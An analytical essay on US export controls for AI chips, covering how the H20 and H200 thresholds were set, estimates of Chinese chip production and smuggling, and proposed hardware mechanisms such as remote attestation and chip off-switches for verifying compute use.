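Yuan and Long (2026) argue in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* that every mainstream GPU has the wrong balance for decoding, with ample arithmetic capacity but too little memory to hold a modern model. If they are right, the 2023 rule pushed Nvidia towards a design that suits decoding better, because it limited arithmetic capacity, which decoding needs least, and did not limit memory.

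People who follow chips closely have also misjudged these trade-offs. Gupta puts the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance, but it has 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed and 119% of its memory bandwidth. *Wafer Wars*, in the specialist newsletter SemiAnalysis, concluded that no hardware permitted under the restrictions could efficiently run large transformers, the design behind nearly all language models. Chips permitted under each version of the rule have since run them efficiently.

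### Searching for the best legal chip

Nvidia's products show what one company chose to sell, which may not be the best chip the rules allow. In *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions* (2025), August Ning and David Wentzlaff of Princeton University looked for that best chip. They identified which architectural parameters the rules limit, explored a large set of compliant designs, and estimated how fast each would run a language model. Their best designs were 4% faster at prefill and 27% faster at decoding than their baseline, a chip that the rules restrict.

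The difference between the two numbers is what we would expect from the H20 arithmetic. Under a TPP limit, designers have little room to speed up prefill, but they can still speed up decoding by changing the memory system. However, both numbers are for paper designs that nobody has manufactured, and a real product would also need software, a buyer and a tolerable price. The numbers are therefore better evidence of which stage a rule constrains than of how any future product will perform.

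Ning and Wentzlaff also asked how well a regulator can predict a chip's usefulness from its specifications. Designs with the same theoretical speed can differ widely in how fast they run a real model. When they added architectural limits to a limit on theoretical speed, the spread of results became up to 42.4 times narrower. A rule that included such limits could control the chips that are good at AI and restrict fewer of the others. For example, they suggest defining gaming chips by features that make them inherently poor at AI instead of by how a company markets them. The 4090D shows why that might be attractive. Finding suitable features is computer architecture research that a policy analyst could not do from a datasheet.

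### Limits on memory

In 2024 BIS issued the first US rule on AI memory, which restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) with more than 2 gigabytes per second of bandwidth per square millimetre of the memory package. Del Sozzo and colleagues explain that the limit does not apply to memory already mounted beside a processor. It therefore restricted supplies to Chinese chip makers, but Nvidia could keep selling the H20 with its HBM attached.

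In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. According to Nvidia's disclosure to investors, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. It therefore restricted the property that made the H20 valuable, which the rule issued about a year and a half earlier had left out. By that summer the administration had agreed to let H20 sales resume under licence, and the main obstacle became the Chinese government, which accused Nvidia of selling an insecure chip.

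### The H200 terms

The H200 is different because Nvidia did not design it to comply with any export rule. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), describes it as essentially an H100 with more memory. Both chips use the same logic die, but the H200 has six stacks of newer HBM where the H100 has five. IFP says both exceed the TPP threshold almost ten times over. That is true of the 1,600 threshold, but the H200's TPP is about 3.3 times the 4,800 threshold.

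President Trump nevertheless agreed in December 2025 to let approved customers in China buy the H200, and BIS formalised the change in January 2026. According to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026), the conditions included third-party review, limits tied to sales to US customers, and a 25% fee for the US government. BIS left the licensing threshold where it was but moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule made exports easier, although it also made memory bandwidth part of the test. The H200 qualifies easily, at 15,800 and 4,800, while AMD's MI325X qualifies narrowly, at about 20,900 and 6,000.

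Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate how this changed the gap between the best Nvidia chip available in the United States, the B300, and the best one Nvidia could export. The B300 has 23.6 times the TPP of the H20 and 3.54 times that of the H200. These ratios agree with the calculations above, since both imply a TPP of about 56,000 for the B300. Per dollar spent, the gap fell from 5.16 times to 2.57 times.

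Even the 3.54 ratio overstates the B300's lead over the H200 for some work. The B300's TPP comes from 4-bit arithmetic, which is too coarse for many training jobs. At 16 bits, the B300 is only about two and a half times as fast as the H200. IFP calculates that unrestricted H200 exports would leave the United States with between 1.2 and 6.7 times China's AI compute, depending on how many chips China bought and how widely developers adopted 4-bit arithmetic. An analyst needs some machine learning knowledge to understand why number formats could change this estimate so much.

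### The AI Overwatch Act

Members of Congress who opposed the H200 sales tried to limit the administration's power to approve them. The AI Overwatch Act, as introduced in the House, would require licences for "covered integrated circuits" going to countries of concern. The Commerce Department would have to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain licences, and Congress could block a licence by enacting a joint resolution (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026.

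Maggie Eastland reported in early December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the later version to the annual defence bill, which had yet to pass. This version goes further, aiming to stop sales of "Blackwell-caliber" chips to China for at least 18 months, and has provisions on remote access to chips abroad. Blackwell is the Nvidia generation that followed the H200 and includes the B300. By the time of her report, Nvidia had already stopped selling licensed H200s to China.

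"Blackwell-caliber" refers to a product generation, so officials need a numerical threshold to apply it. The H200 has a TPP of 15,800 and the B200, an early Blackwell chip, has about 36,000, so any threshold between the two would separate the chips now on sale. The exact number still matters because Nvidia could design a new chip to fall below it. A B300 contains two dies, and a single-die version would have a TPP of about 28,000. A threshold of 30,000 would allow that chip, while one of 21,000, the ceiling in the H200 rule, would not. A density test would not distinguish the half-size chip from the full one, since halving both the speed and the area leaves the density unchanged.

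Any fixed threshold also weakens as chips get faster. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips has doubled every 1.43 years. If that continues, the best chips will be about twice as fast at the end of an 18-month ban as at the start.

### Would better engineering advice have prevented the redesigns?

Manufacturers can always design a chip just below a threshold, so good drafting can only make that chip less useful for the purposes that worry the government. The 2022 rule did this badly, because the best legal chip kept all of the H100's 16-bit speed. The 2023 rule did much better on arithmetic, cutting the best legal chip's TPP by 85%, but failed on memory.

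The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took technical advice on both rules. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it says it consulted its technical advisory committees before October 2022 and engaged "extensively" with them afterwards to revise the chip parameters. BIS also hears from industry through these committees, so some of the advice came from companies that stood to lose sales. BIS has not published what the committees recommended in 2022, and officials may have gone ahead despite a warning about slower interconnects.

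There is good evidence that officials wanted a narrow rule. Kendler said they had scoped it for "the least possible impact on commercial activity". Her briefing described the two conditions correctly, so officials understood that a fast chip with slow links would need no licence. BIS also used the rule to ask the public whether it should control a broader range of chips. This does not prove that officials expected Nvidia to build such a chip within weeks. They were also in a hurry. BIS later argued that a six-month delay before the rule took effect would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment and parts.

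There is stronger evidence that the Commerce Department accepted the H20. In December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo threatened to immediately control any chip redesigned to do AI while staying within the limits. Later that month, as Nvidia was preparing its new Chinese chips, she said that the company could and should sell AI chips to China for commercial uses, so long as they were not powerful enough to train frontier models. Her remarks suggest that the department knew a redesign was coming and was prepared to tolerate one that was weak at training. The H20 more or less fitted that description. It stayed on sale for over a year after its specifications became public, so the delay cannot be explained by the department not knowing them.

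Officials probably underestimated how much inference would matter. Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023), a law firm's summary, shows that BIS described even the lower tier in terms of chips that could train large AI systems. Developers have since come to rely much more on long inference runs, which involve a lot of decoding. A chip architect could have told BIS in 2023 that the H20 would decode well. But predicting whether decoding would become a security concern meant forecasting how machine learning would develop, and many people in that field would have got it wrong too.

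So the A800 and H20 are weaker evidence for a shortage of engineers than 80,000 Hours suggests, and the H200 is no evidence for one, since the administration licensed a chip it knew exceeded the threshold. The best evidence for the value of technical skill is the improvement in the rules between 2022 and 2023. After a year of detailed consultation, BIS replaced a condition that Nvidia had avoided by slowing some links with one that forced it to give up most of the chip's arithmetic performance. Officials may also have become more willing to accept a broader rule during that year, so the improvement may not be due to engineers alone.

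A policy analyst can learn in an afternoon to check a chip against a published threshold, which takes multiplication, a datasheet and attention to footnotes. Knowing that a limit on TPP barely affects decoding takes a working grasp of both chips and language models. Before publishing a threshold, BIS could ask architects to find the best chip that the draft would allow, much as Ning and Wentzlaff did after the rules came out. Such a search in 2023 would very likely have found something close to the H20, and officials could then have decided openly whether to let Nvidia sell it.

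## Semiconductor supply chains: production estimates and the tracing of diverted chips

An export limit holds back a country's AI only if the country cannot make or smuggle in enough chips. The term "supply-chain expertise" covers the study of both production and smuggling, which have little in common. Estimating what a country can make requires knowledge of fabs, while finding smuggled chips mostly requires people who can read customs records, company registers and contracts, often in Chinese.

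### From wafers to finished chips

To estimate a country's output, an analyst starts with the number of dies that fit on a wafer. A standard wafer is 300 mm across and has an area of about 70,700 mm², which is 88 times the area of an 800 mm² die, roughly the size of the H100's. Fewer than 88 whole dies fit because dies are rectangular and the wafer is round. A common approximation for the number lost at the edge is the wafer's circumference divided by the square root of twice the die area. That comes to about 24 dies, which leaves about 64 per wafer.

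Some of the 64 won't work, because a single speck of dust can ruin a die. If defects fall at random, the average number per die is the die's area times the defect density, and the share of dies with no defects is:

yield = exp(−area × defect density)

An 800 mm² die covers 8 cm². At 0.1 defects per cm² it has 0.8 defects on average, so the yield is exp(−0.8), or 45%, and the wafer gives about 29 good dies. At 0.3 defects per cm² the yield is exp(−2.4), or 9%, and the wafer gives about 6 good dies.

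Real fabs usually do better than this because defects tend to cluster on the same dies, and designers include spare circuits so that a die with one fault may still be saleable. Designers can also switch to smaller dies. A wafer holds about 143 dies of 400 mm², of which about 43 work at 0.3 defects per cm². That is enough for 21 products with two dies each, compared with 6 products that each use one large die. An outsider who didn't know about the redesign would underestimate production by a factor of more than three.

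Working dies still need packaging and memory. Suppose a country processes 5,000 wafers of 800 mm² dies a month, and each finished product uses two dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Suppose also that the country can get 3 million stacks a year, and that packaging ruins one product in ten.

| Step | 0.1 defects per cm² | 0.3 defects per cm² |
|---|---:|---:|
| Good dies per wafer | 29 | 6 |
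| Good dies per year | 1,740,000 | 360,000 |
| Products the dies could supply | 870,000 | 180,000 |
| Products the HBM could supply | 375,000 | 375,000 |
| Finished products after packaging losses | 337,500 | 162,000 |

These inputs are invented, but they show why an analyst has to check every stage. At the lower defect density, memory is the limit and more than half the good dies go unused, so cutting off HBM would greatly reduce output. At the higher density, the dies run out first, and extra HBM would not increase output. A threefold error in the defect density causes a fivefold error in the estimate of good dies, but only about a twofold error in the estimate of finished products.

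Outsiders have to infer the actual inputs to a production estimate from incomplete information. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* cites industry insiders who put the yield of China's advanced process at about 40%, compared with the usual 80%. What that figure implies depends heavily on die size, which isn't given. For an 800 mm² die, a 40% yield implies about 0.11 defects per cm². If the insiders meant a 100 mm² phone processor, the same process would produce only one working 800 mm² die for every 24 wafers. SMIC, China's largest foundry, is making AI processors for Huawei in quantity, so the figure probably refers to large dies.

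Wafer numbers are no easier to estimate. Dutch controls keep China from buying the best lithography machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. SMIC instead uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and, as IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) explains, exposes each wafer several times to print fine enough lines. This costs more, lowers the yield and takes more machine time, so each machine finishes fewer wafers. Hindustan Times quotes an estimate that Chinese fabs have more than doubled their stock of DUV machines since the end of 2023, to 340 or more. But China also makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, the ordinary kind used in cars and appliances, and it needs DUV machines to expand that production. A count of machines therefore gives at most a ceiling on AI chip output.

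### Why forecasts of Huawei's output disagree

Huawei's Ascend processors are China's main alternative to Nvidia's chips. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House subcommittee that Huawei could make at most 200,000 of them that year. SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000 a few months later. Huawei doesn't publish its output, so outsiders can't tell how accurate either figure was. Much of the gap could come from differences in what they counted.

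The most likely cause is a stockpile of Ascend dies that TSMC made for intermediaries secretly buying for Huawei. Gregory Allen put the total at more than two million. Kessler was describing production capacity, which would exclude those dies. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading product in 2025, contains two dies, so two million dies could supply a million 910Cs without any production by SMIC. The two-die design also makes "chips" ambiguous, since 200,000 finished products need 400,000 dies.

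Huawei had also stockpiled foreign HBM before the United States restricted it in 2024, and SemiAnalysis expected memory to become the main limit once that stock ran out. An analyst who knew SMIC's exact yield could still have badly misestimated production in 2025 without knowing about the stockpiles, and finding them requires investigative work.

### Which tools China can make for itself

Output in later years depends on whether China can buy or build more chipmaking tools. *Inside Beijing’s Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Tavenner, 2026), a CSET analysis of 2025 sales data, found that Chinese toolmakers had gained market share in fabrication, particularly in ion implanters, deposition tools, and etch and clean tools. Ion implanters fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity, deposition tools add thin layers of material, and etch and clean tools remove material.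 Lithography was still one of the Chinese toolmakers' weakest segments, and they lost some share in every major category of assembly, test and packaging tool.

The gains started from a low base. In its previous edition, CSET found that Chinese firms' share of world sales rose from 2% in 2019 to 7% in 2024 for deposition tools, and from under 3% to almost 9% for etch and clean tools. China's position is weaker at the leading edge than these figures suggest. Its share was under 1% in atomic layer deposition, which builds up films one layer of atoms at a time and is critical for the most advanced chips. In lithography, Dutch and Japanese suppliers held 96% of the market. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, estimates that China makes about five DUV machines a year, compared with ASML's 130, and reports that a Chinese EUV prototype has yet to make any chips.

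CSET's figures are shares of worldwide revenue, based on what toolmakers report to the research firm TechInsights, and they don't show where a tool went. Figures for the Chinese market alone are much higher. In *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*, an article in the Korean newspaper ETNews, 이 (2026) reports that Chinese tools account for about 23% of what Chinese firms spend on new equipment but 35% of the equipment installed in their fabs. Normally the installed share would be lower, because China's toolmakers have been growing and the fabs still contain many older foreign machines. It is probably higher because an imported lithography machine costs far more than most other tools, so foreign suppliers take a bigger share of the money than of the machines.

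A fast-growing market share is also easy to mistake for a large one. Yole Group, a market research firm, lists ion implantation among the categories where China still relies heavily on foreign suppliers, while Tavenner names it among the areas of greatest gain. Both can be true if Chinese suppliers have a small share that is rising fast.

The categories can mislead someone who doesn't know how a chip is put together. CSET's earlier edition gives China 7% of the market for "advanced packaging" tools. That figure doesn't by itself show how well China could equip its own HBM production, because the category covers only fabrication tools adapted for packaging. HBM makers also depend on machines that bond one die on top of another, which CSET counts under a different heading, where China had lost share since 2019.

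### What the tool data mean for the Match Act

Members of Congress introduced the Match Act in April 2026 to bring Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking tools into line with American ones. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, the original bill banned immersion DUV lithography machines and cryogenic etch tools from all of China, but an early amendment dropped the etch tools. The bill also named five Chinese companies, including SMIC and Huawei, whose fabs would face a presumption of denial for other equipment and spare parts. Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, though Hindustan Times later reported eight months. If they refused, the United States could claim jurisdiction over foreign machines that contain American technology.

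CSET's findings support the choice of lithography. If foreign firms stopped selling etch tools to China, two Chinese companies, NAURA and AMEC, would be ready to take some of the orders, since each had around 5% of the world market for dry etch tools in 2024. No Chinese company could replace ASML's deliveries at close to their present volume. But CSET warns that market share is a lagging indicator and a poor guide to what a particular company can build. A Chinese lithography machine good enough for advanced chips would not appear in sales data until well after engineers had worked out how to build it.

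A ban on sales would also leave hundreds of DUV machines in Chinese fabs, so the bill's rules on servicing matter a great deal. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out that American toolmakers are barred from servicing equipment in China's advanced fabs, while ASML and Tokyo Electron are not. The original bill would have closed that gap. Eastland reports that congressional negotiators later softened it to require US permission for foreign firms to service restricted tools, instead of banning them outright. In early December 2026 the bill was in the same pending defence package as the AI Overwatch Act.

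Supporters of a servicing ban expect machines to lose output without ASML's parts and software, while critics expect China to learn to maintain them. Hindustan Times quotes a pseudonymous lithography veteran who thinks the machines would probably pass to a Chinese firm, Shanghai Aishengna, which could hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart to study them. Who is right depends on how long a DUV machine stays accurate without the manufacturer's help and how quickly other engineers could learn to maintain it. Neither can be estimated from market data, but people who have maintained these machines could probably give a useful range.

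Under the softer version, an official who approves a repair needs to judge what the fab will do with the extra capacity, because SMIC can use a DUV machine for Ascend dies or for car chips. IO+ reports that the ASML service revenue at stake is usually estimated at $1 billion to $1.5 billion, and that as much as $9 billion in total Chinese sales could be at risk.

### Following chips through customs and company records

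Investigators can trace smuggled chips through trade data and business records. Yields don't help, because the chips have already left the fab. All Eyes on Wagner (2025), a group of open-source investigators, found in trade data that Etron Vietnam Technologies had sent batches of 8 and 16 Nvidia A100s to Elb International, a Hong Kong company. An industry association's records linked Etron Vietnam to a website owned by a Chinese company with almost the same name. The investigators concluded that the chips were bound for Suzhou Etron Technologies, in mainland China.

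Following that chain of evidence doesn't require knowing how a GPU works. The evidence also doesn't prove delivery, because a shared website is only evidence of a business link and the shipments can be traced only as far as Hong Kong. The investigators found six such shipments to two Chinese companies, worth $642,060 in total.

Larger studies use the same methods. In *Covert Compute*, the nonprofit research group C4ADS (2026) combined Chinese government records, trade data from Southeast Asia and corporate filings. It identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Costello (2026), working for the data company WireScreen,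 examined more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and traced a network of 374 companies linked to them.

A fact sheet from the same investigation, C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), describes a state-owned telecoms institute that bought four A100s for what it called a communications management platform. The supplier was a subsidiary of the state-linked conglomerate Tsinghua Unigroup and was not an authorised Nvidia distributor. Tracing this purchase required finding the chips in a Chinese contract, identifying the supplier's parent company and checking Nvidia's list of distributors. A little hardware knowledge also helps, because the Nvidia product in another contract, for a Peking University hospital, was a network switch, which is subject to export controls but does no AI computing itself.

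Chinese procurement documents don't always show that chips were diverted. Shanghai Maritime University sought two A800s and ten RTX 4090 gaming cards, but C4ADS found only the tender, so there may never have been a sale. A Chinese contract from 2025 doesn't show when the chips entered the country. Nvidia could sell the A800 to China without a licence until October 2023, so a reseller could have filled the university's order from legal stock. Reselling restricted chips inside China is also not a crime there.

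C4ADS says its totals almost certainly understate the trade because it counted only chips that the documents name. That seems right, since buyers have good reason to avoid naming the product in a public record. The study is therefore good evidence of the routes chips take, but very weak evidence of how many chips travel along them.

### The criminal cases and Megaspeed

Prosecutors can demand documents and seize messages, so their cases involve far larger quantities. In March 2026 they charged three people connected with the American server maker Supermicro, including its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw. Fortune (2026) reports that the alleged scheme was worth $2.5 billion. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* reports that prosecutors allege the defendants sent servers to China through Taiwan and Southeast Asia, and faked documents and used dummy equipment to get through audits. In a second case that month,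 authorities arrested three people accused of ordering 750 servers, worth about $170 million, and signing false certificates.

These are charges, and not all of the $2.5 billion in servers is known to have reached China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes that prosecutors explicitly claim only that servers worth $510 million arrived there, in April and May 2025. Prosecutors also say the intermediary diverted most of its servers to China, which would imply at least half the total.

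The evidence is firmer for a smaller case involving a company called Hao Global. According to court documents reported by The Wire China, the company bought 60 circuit boards, each able to hold up to eight H100s, from Lenovo for $10.8 million in October 2024. Hsu, acting for Hao Global, told Lenovo's compliance staff that the chips were for a user in the United States, but the real buyer was in Shenzhen. A courier collected the boards in North Carolina and flew them from New York to Singapore and on to Hong Kong. Epoch AI, relying on a plea deal, counts 1,776 H100s in the whole scheme. Lenovo's staff could have caught the lie through ordinary due diligence, by checking whether the American user existed and had ordered the chips.

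The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, involves more money, but less has been established. According to C4ADS, the company imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, and its ultimate owners may have ties to China. Scripps News' *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* reports that the company began in 2015 as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming firm. It took its present name in March 2023.

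The main quantitative evidence is a gap between two counts of Megaspeed's GPUs. Epoch AI quotes press reports that the company imported at least 136,000, while Nvidia's inventory of its sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, or they may have been in transit, in storage or at a site Nvidia hadn't visited. A letter from Senator Cotton's office cites a report that US officials found chips still boxed at a Malaysian data centre, which would fit the storage explanation for at least some of them.

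US officials have confirmed only the steps of their investigation into Megaspeed. The Commerce Department began it in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed in person that June, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024*. The Justice Department then took over and opened a criminal case. Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* notes that by mid-November 2026 the authorities had disclosed no charges and had not established that any diversion took place. Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases. They warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role, and are still investigating the company and six other people.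 Megaspeed says it complies with US export law.

Some of the suspected conduct may have been legal. Chinese companies can generally rent chips in other countries, subject to some restrictions, so Chinese customers at a Malaysian data centre would not by themselves show a violation. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a *New York Times* report that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving Nvidia chips for eight months after Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. Nvidia says the Commerce Department had given permission. If so, an investigator needs to know the terms of that permission before calling the shipments a breach.

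### How many chips get through

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. The estimate is based on two methods and has a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The first estimate starts from known cases of chips leaving legitimate channels, which add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduces that figure to account for allegations that may be false or overstated, then divides by the share of smuggling it thinks is detected. If 200,000 H100-equivalents remain after that reduction, a detection rate of 80% implies a total of 250,000, while a rate of 10% implies 2 million. Nobody knows the true rate, so Epoch AI uses a median of about 25%, influenced by how often investigators detect tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its main text gives the range as 10 to 80%, but a footnote gives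 10 to 60%.

The second method estimates the number of diverted chips from vendors' sales inside China. Epoch AI multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells in a year, then adds an allowance for chips that bypass the open market. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 vendors, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. These ranges come largely from journalists who contacted vendors.

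The first method gives a median of 530,000 and the second 700,000. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but other features of the estimate should reduce confidence in it. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases make up almost 90% of the known diversion, and no court has ruled on either. Epoch AI combined the methods by averaging random draws from each, which narrows the range without new evidence. The combined range starts at 290,000, which is higher than the low end of either method's own range.

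Earlier estimates don't provide much independent support. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the think tank CNAS, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk's analyst used their figure as the starting point for a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI borrowed much of its vendor model from Grunewald and Fist.

Hardware knowledge matters at one step of this calculation, converting chips to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI counts the roughly 80,000 chips in the Supermicro case as 141,000 H100-equivalents because it assumes half were newer B200s. An analyst who treated every chip as an H100 would understate the compute by over 40%. Anyone who can read a datasheet can do the conversion, but analysts have to learn the mix of chip models from invoices and informants.

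### Which skills found the chips

In the cases that outsiders have traced, the useful clue usually came from a document that showed, for example, a false end user, a reseller without credentials or two companies sharing a website. Finding such clues requires the ability to read Chinese, patience with trade data and knowledge of what a normal transaction looks like. A customs investigator with a list of Nvidia part numbers would be more useful for this work than a chip designer who reads no Chinese. Lawyers have to work out which rule applied on the day of shipment and whether the seller knew the destination.

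Engineers matter more when someone inspects the machines. If the Supermicro allegations are true, auditors accepted dummy equipment as genuine. An inspector who knew the product might have asked to switch a server on, or compared its serial numbers with the factory's. But even a competent inspection only confirms what is there on that day. In another case in Epoch AI's database, a broker's $120 million order for 2,400 chips was so large that Nvidia sent staff to confirm that the buyer had installed them properly, and Epoch AI still lists the chips as smuggled.

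The known cases are also a biased sample, because smugglers who keep their names out of contracts and customs filings are harder to catch this way. According to Tom's Hardware, US prosecutors had charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations by November 2026. Nobody knows whether more translators or more engineers would help most in finding the rest. That depends partly on whether chips can report their location, as the proposed Chip Security Act would require for some exports. Engineers would have to build and test that system before investigators could use it.

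## Hardware security and cryptography: design studies and laboratory tests

If prosecutors are right, auditors in the Supermicro case mistook dummy machines for working servers. Remote attestation would have been a better test, because a dummy has no secret key to sign a reply with. Many proposals for checking chips remotely, including ping-based location verification, rely on remote attestation.

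### Remote attestation, step by step

Attestation begins at the factory, where the manufacturer gives each chip its own secret key, often by burning it into microscopic fuses. The manufacturer also signs a certificate for the matching public key. The chip can then sign messages with the secret key, and anyone who has the public key can check which chip signed them. Hardware security engineers design the circuit that stores the key and assess whether the chip's owner could extract it. Cryptographers choose the signature scheme. Ansari notes that replacing a scheme built into hardware means replacing the hardware, so a poor choice is expensive.

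When the chip starts, it records which firmware it is running. Before handing over control, each piece of firmware calculates a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the code changes) of the next piece and stores it where later software cannot overwrite it. Firmware engineers build this process. Security auditors check the approved firmware for flaws, because a correct hash shows only that the chip is running the expected code.

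The verifier, perhaps a regulator's server, then sends the chip a random number and requests a report. The chip signs the random number together with the stored hashes. If the owner reused an old report, it would contain the wrong number. Cryptographers who specialise in protocols design this exchange and must also ensure that one chip cannot answer for another.

Finally, the verifier checks the certificate, the signature and the random number, and compares the hashes with a list of approved firmware. Software does this almost instantly, but systems engineers have to keep the list current, and policy specialists have to decide what a mismatch means. If 1% of a company's 20,000 chips run last year's firmware, the verifier will find 200 mismatches even though nobody has cheated.

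Most of this already exists. Ansari, summarising a RAND report, says the H100 has keys fused in at manufacture, checks its signed firmware at start-up, and produces attestation reports that a protected part of the server's main processor can verify. Nvidia designed these features for cloud computing, where several customers share a provider's machines and want to keep their data private.

The same features need to be much more secure when they are used for governance. A cloud provider has little reason to take its own servers apart to spy on a customer, but a company or state that wants to break a rule may have the chips in its own building for years. Researchers with physical access to machines have defeated some confidential-computing protections. The industry usually replies that these products are not meant to stop sophisticated physical attacks, a position for which Ansari cites the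 Confidential Computing Consortium.

A valid report identifies the chip and its firmware, but it doesn't answer most of a regulator's questions, such as whether the chip is training a model, for how long and with what data. Someone would have to write trusted software to record those facts, which Ansari considers a research problem for AI chips. He adds that confidential computing on GPUs does not yet work across several chips, which would rule out using it for frontier training. The 2025 report he cites for this also mentions Nvidia's plan to add multi-chip support, so the limit may no longer hold.

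### What the main proposals depend on

RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, describes two ways to restrict a chip after its sale. Under "offline licensing", a chip would drop to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expired. Under "fixed set", it could exchange data quickly only with a group of chips approved in advance. Offline licensing needs cryptographers to make sure the chip can recognise a genuine renewal, and chip architects to put the restriction where the owner can't bypass it.

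Limiting the links between chips also takes machine learning expertise. One proposal, which grew out of a request for comment by the Bureau of Industry and Security, would limit chips to less than 1 gigabyte per second when communicating outside their approved group, compared with 900 gigabytes per second between neighbouring H100s. Ansari found no quantitative study of which limit would prevent frontier training and still allow other large computing jobs. Choosing that limit would require knowing how training jobs divide their work and how much data each part has to send.

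*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a CNAS report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, discusses a similar restriction and chips that need periodic authorisation. By its estimate, leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and another four years would pass before enough of the new chips were in use, for a total of five and a half to eight years. The estimate also suggests that most of the specialists would have to work at chip companies, since only those companies can change their own designs. A think tank or agency mainly needs people who can write a specification and judge whether a company has met it.

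The most ambitious design is in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), by James Petrie, Aarne and colleagues. A second, trusted processor would sit beside the AI chip, with both sealed in an enclosure. All data going to or from the AI chip would pass through the trusted processor, so it could count operations, check licences and keep signed records. If someone opened the enclosure, the processor would erase its keys. Building this would take specialists in tamper detection, designers of secure processors, and chip architects who could work out how much the extra processor slows the AI chip. According to Ansari, nobody has published an estimate of this slowdown. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones to compromise on security.

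Petrie has also designed an off-switch made of thousands of small blocks spread across the chip, each of which would disable its own part of the chip if the licence ran out. With 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors each, the design would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari thinks 40,000 is too few once designers add protection against physical attack, based on what such protection requires in smartcards and payment terminals. But even if each block had to be four times as large, the design would use only 2% of the transistors. His objection therefore affects the number of transistors needed more than the feasibility of the design. A policy analyst would need an engineer who has designed secure smartcards to say whether four times is realistic.

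*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to direct evidence of who is needed. The report grew out of an August 2024 workshop for researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy. It covers offline licensing and ways to verify training, inference, location and the number of chips in a cluster. To verify a cluster, for example, chips could encrypt the data they send one another, so that only chips with the right keys could join. The open problems it lists include resisting attacks by states, protecting the owner's commercial secrets, and making one mechanism work on many kinds of chip and network. The list of participants shows which fields the organisers thought relevant, but nobody tested whether a narrower group would have missed something.

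These four studies are also less independent than they look, because Aarne, Kulp and Petrie each helped write two of them. The studies are good evidence of the skills a proposal would require, since building a sealed enclosure takes knowledge of how people break into them. But they don't show that a government will demand the design or that a chip company will make it. If neither happens, the field will need a few people to keep the option open rather than the large engineering teams that production would require.

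### Which mechanisms are ready

Ansari rates the 20 mechanisms in his taxonomy on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". He considers cloud billing records, rough power monitoring, on-site inspection and export controls deployable now. Counting operations on the chip, cryptographic proof of training, the sealed trusted processor and hardware off-switches all "require R&D", meaning they are plausible but lack working prototypes. He gives the "speculative" rating to a system that would require several governments to approve a training run cryptographically before it could start.

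Ansari then asks how well each mechanism would suit domestic regulation, a bilateral agreement, a multilateral treaty and voluntary action by industry. Domestic regulators can do a lot with existing tools. A treaty between rivals most needs metering, proof of training and off-switches, which are still at the research stage. But Ansari also rates on-site inspection and power monitoring as strong fits for a treaty, so a treaty could start with those, although power readings do little to limit hidden work.

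The ratings are one author's reading of published work, and he says he did not consult a panel of experts. They also go out of date quickly. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that nobody had published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use, or systematically tested such detectors against operators who disguise their work. Researchers had done both by November.

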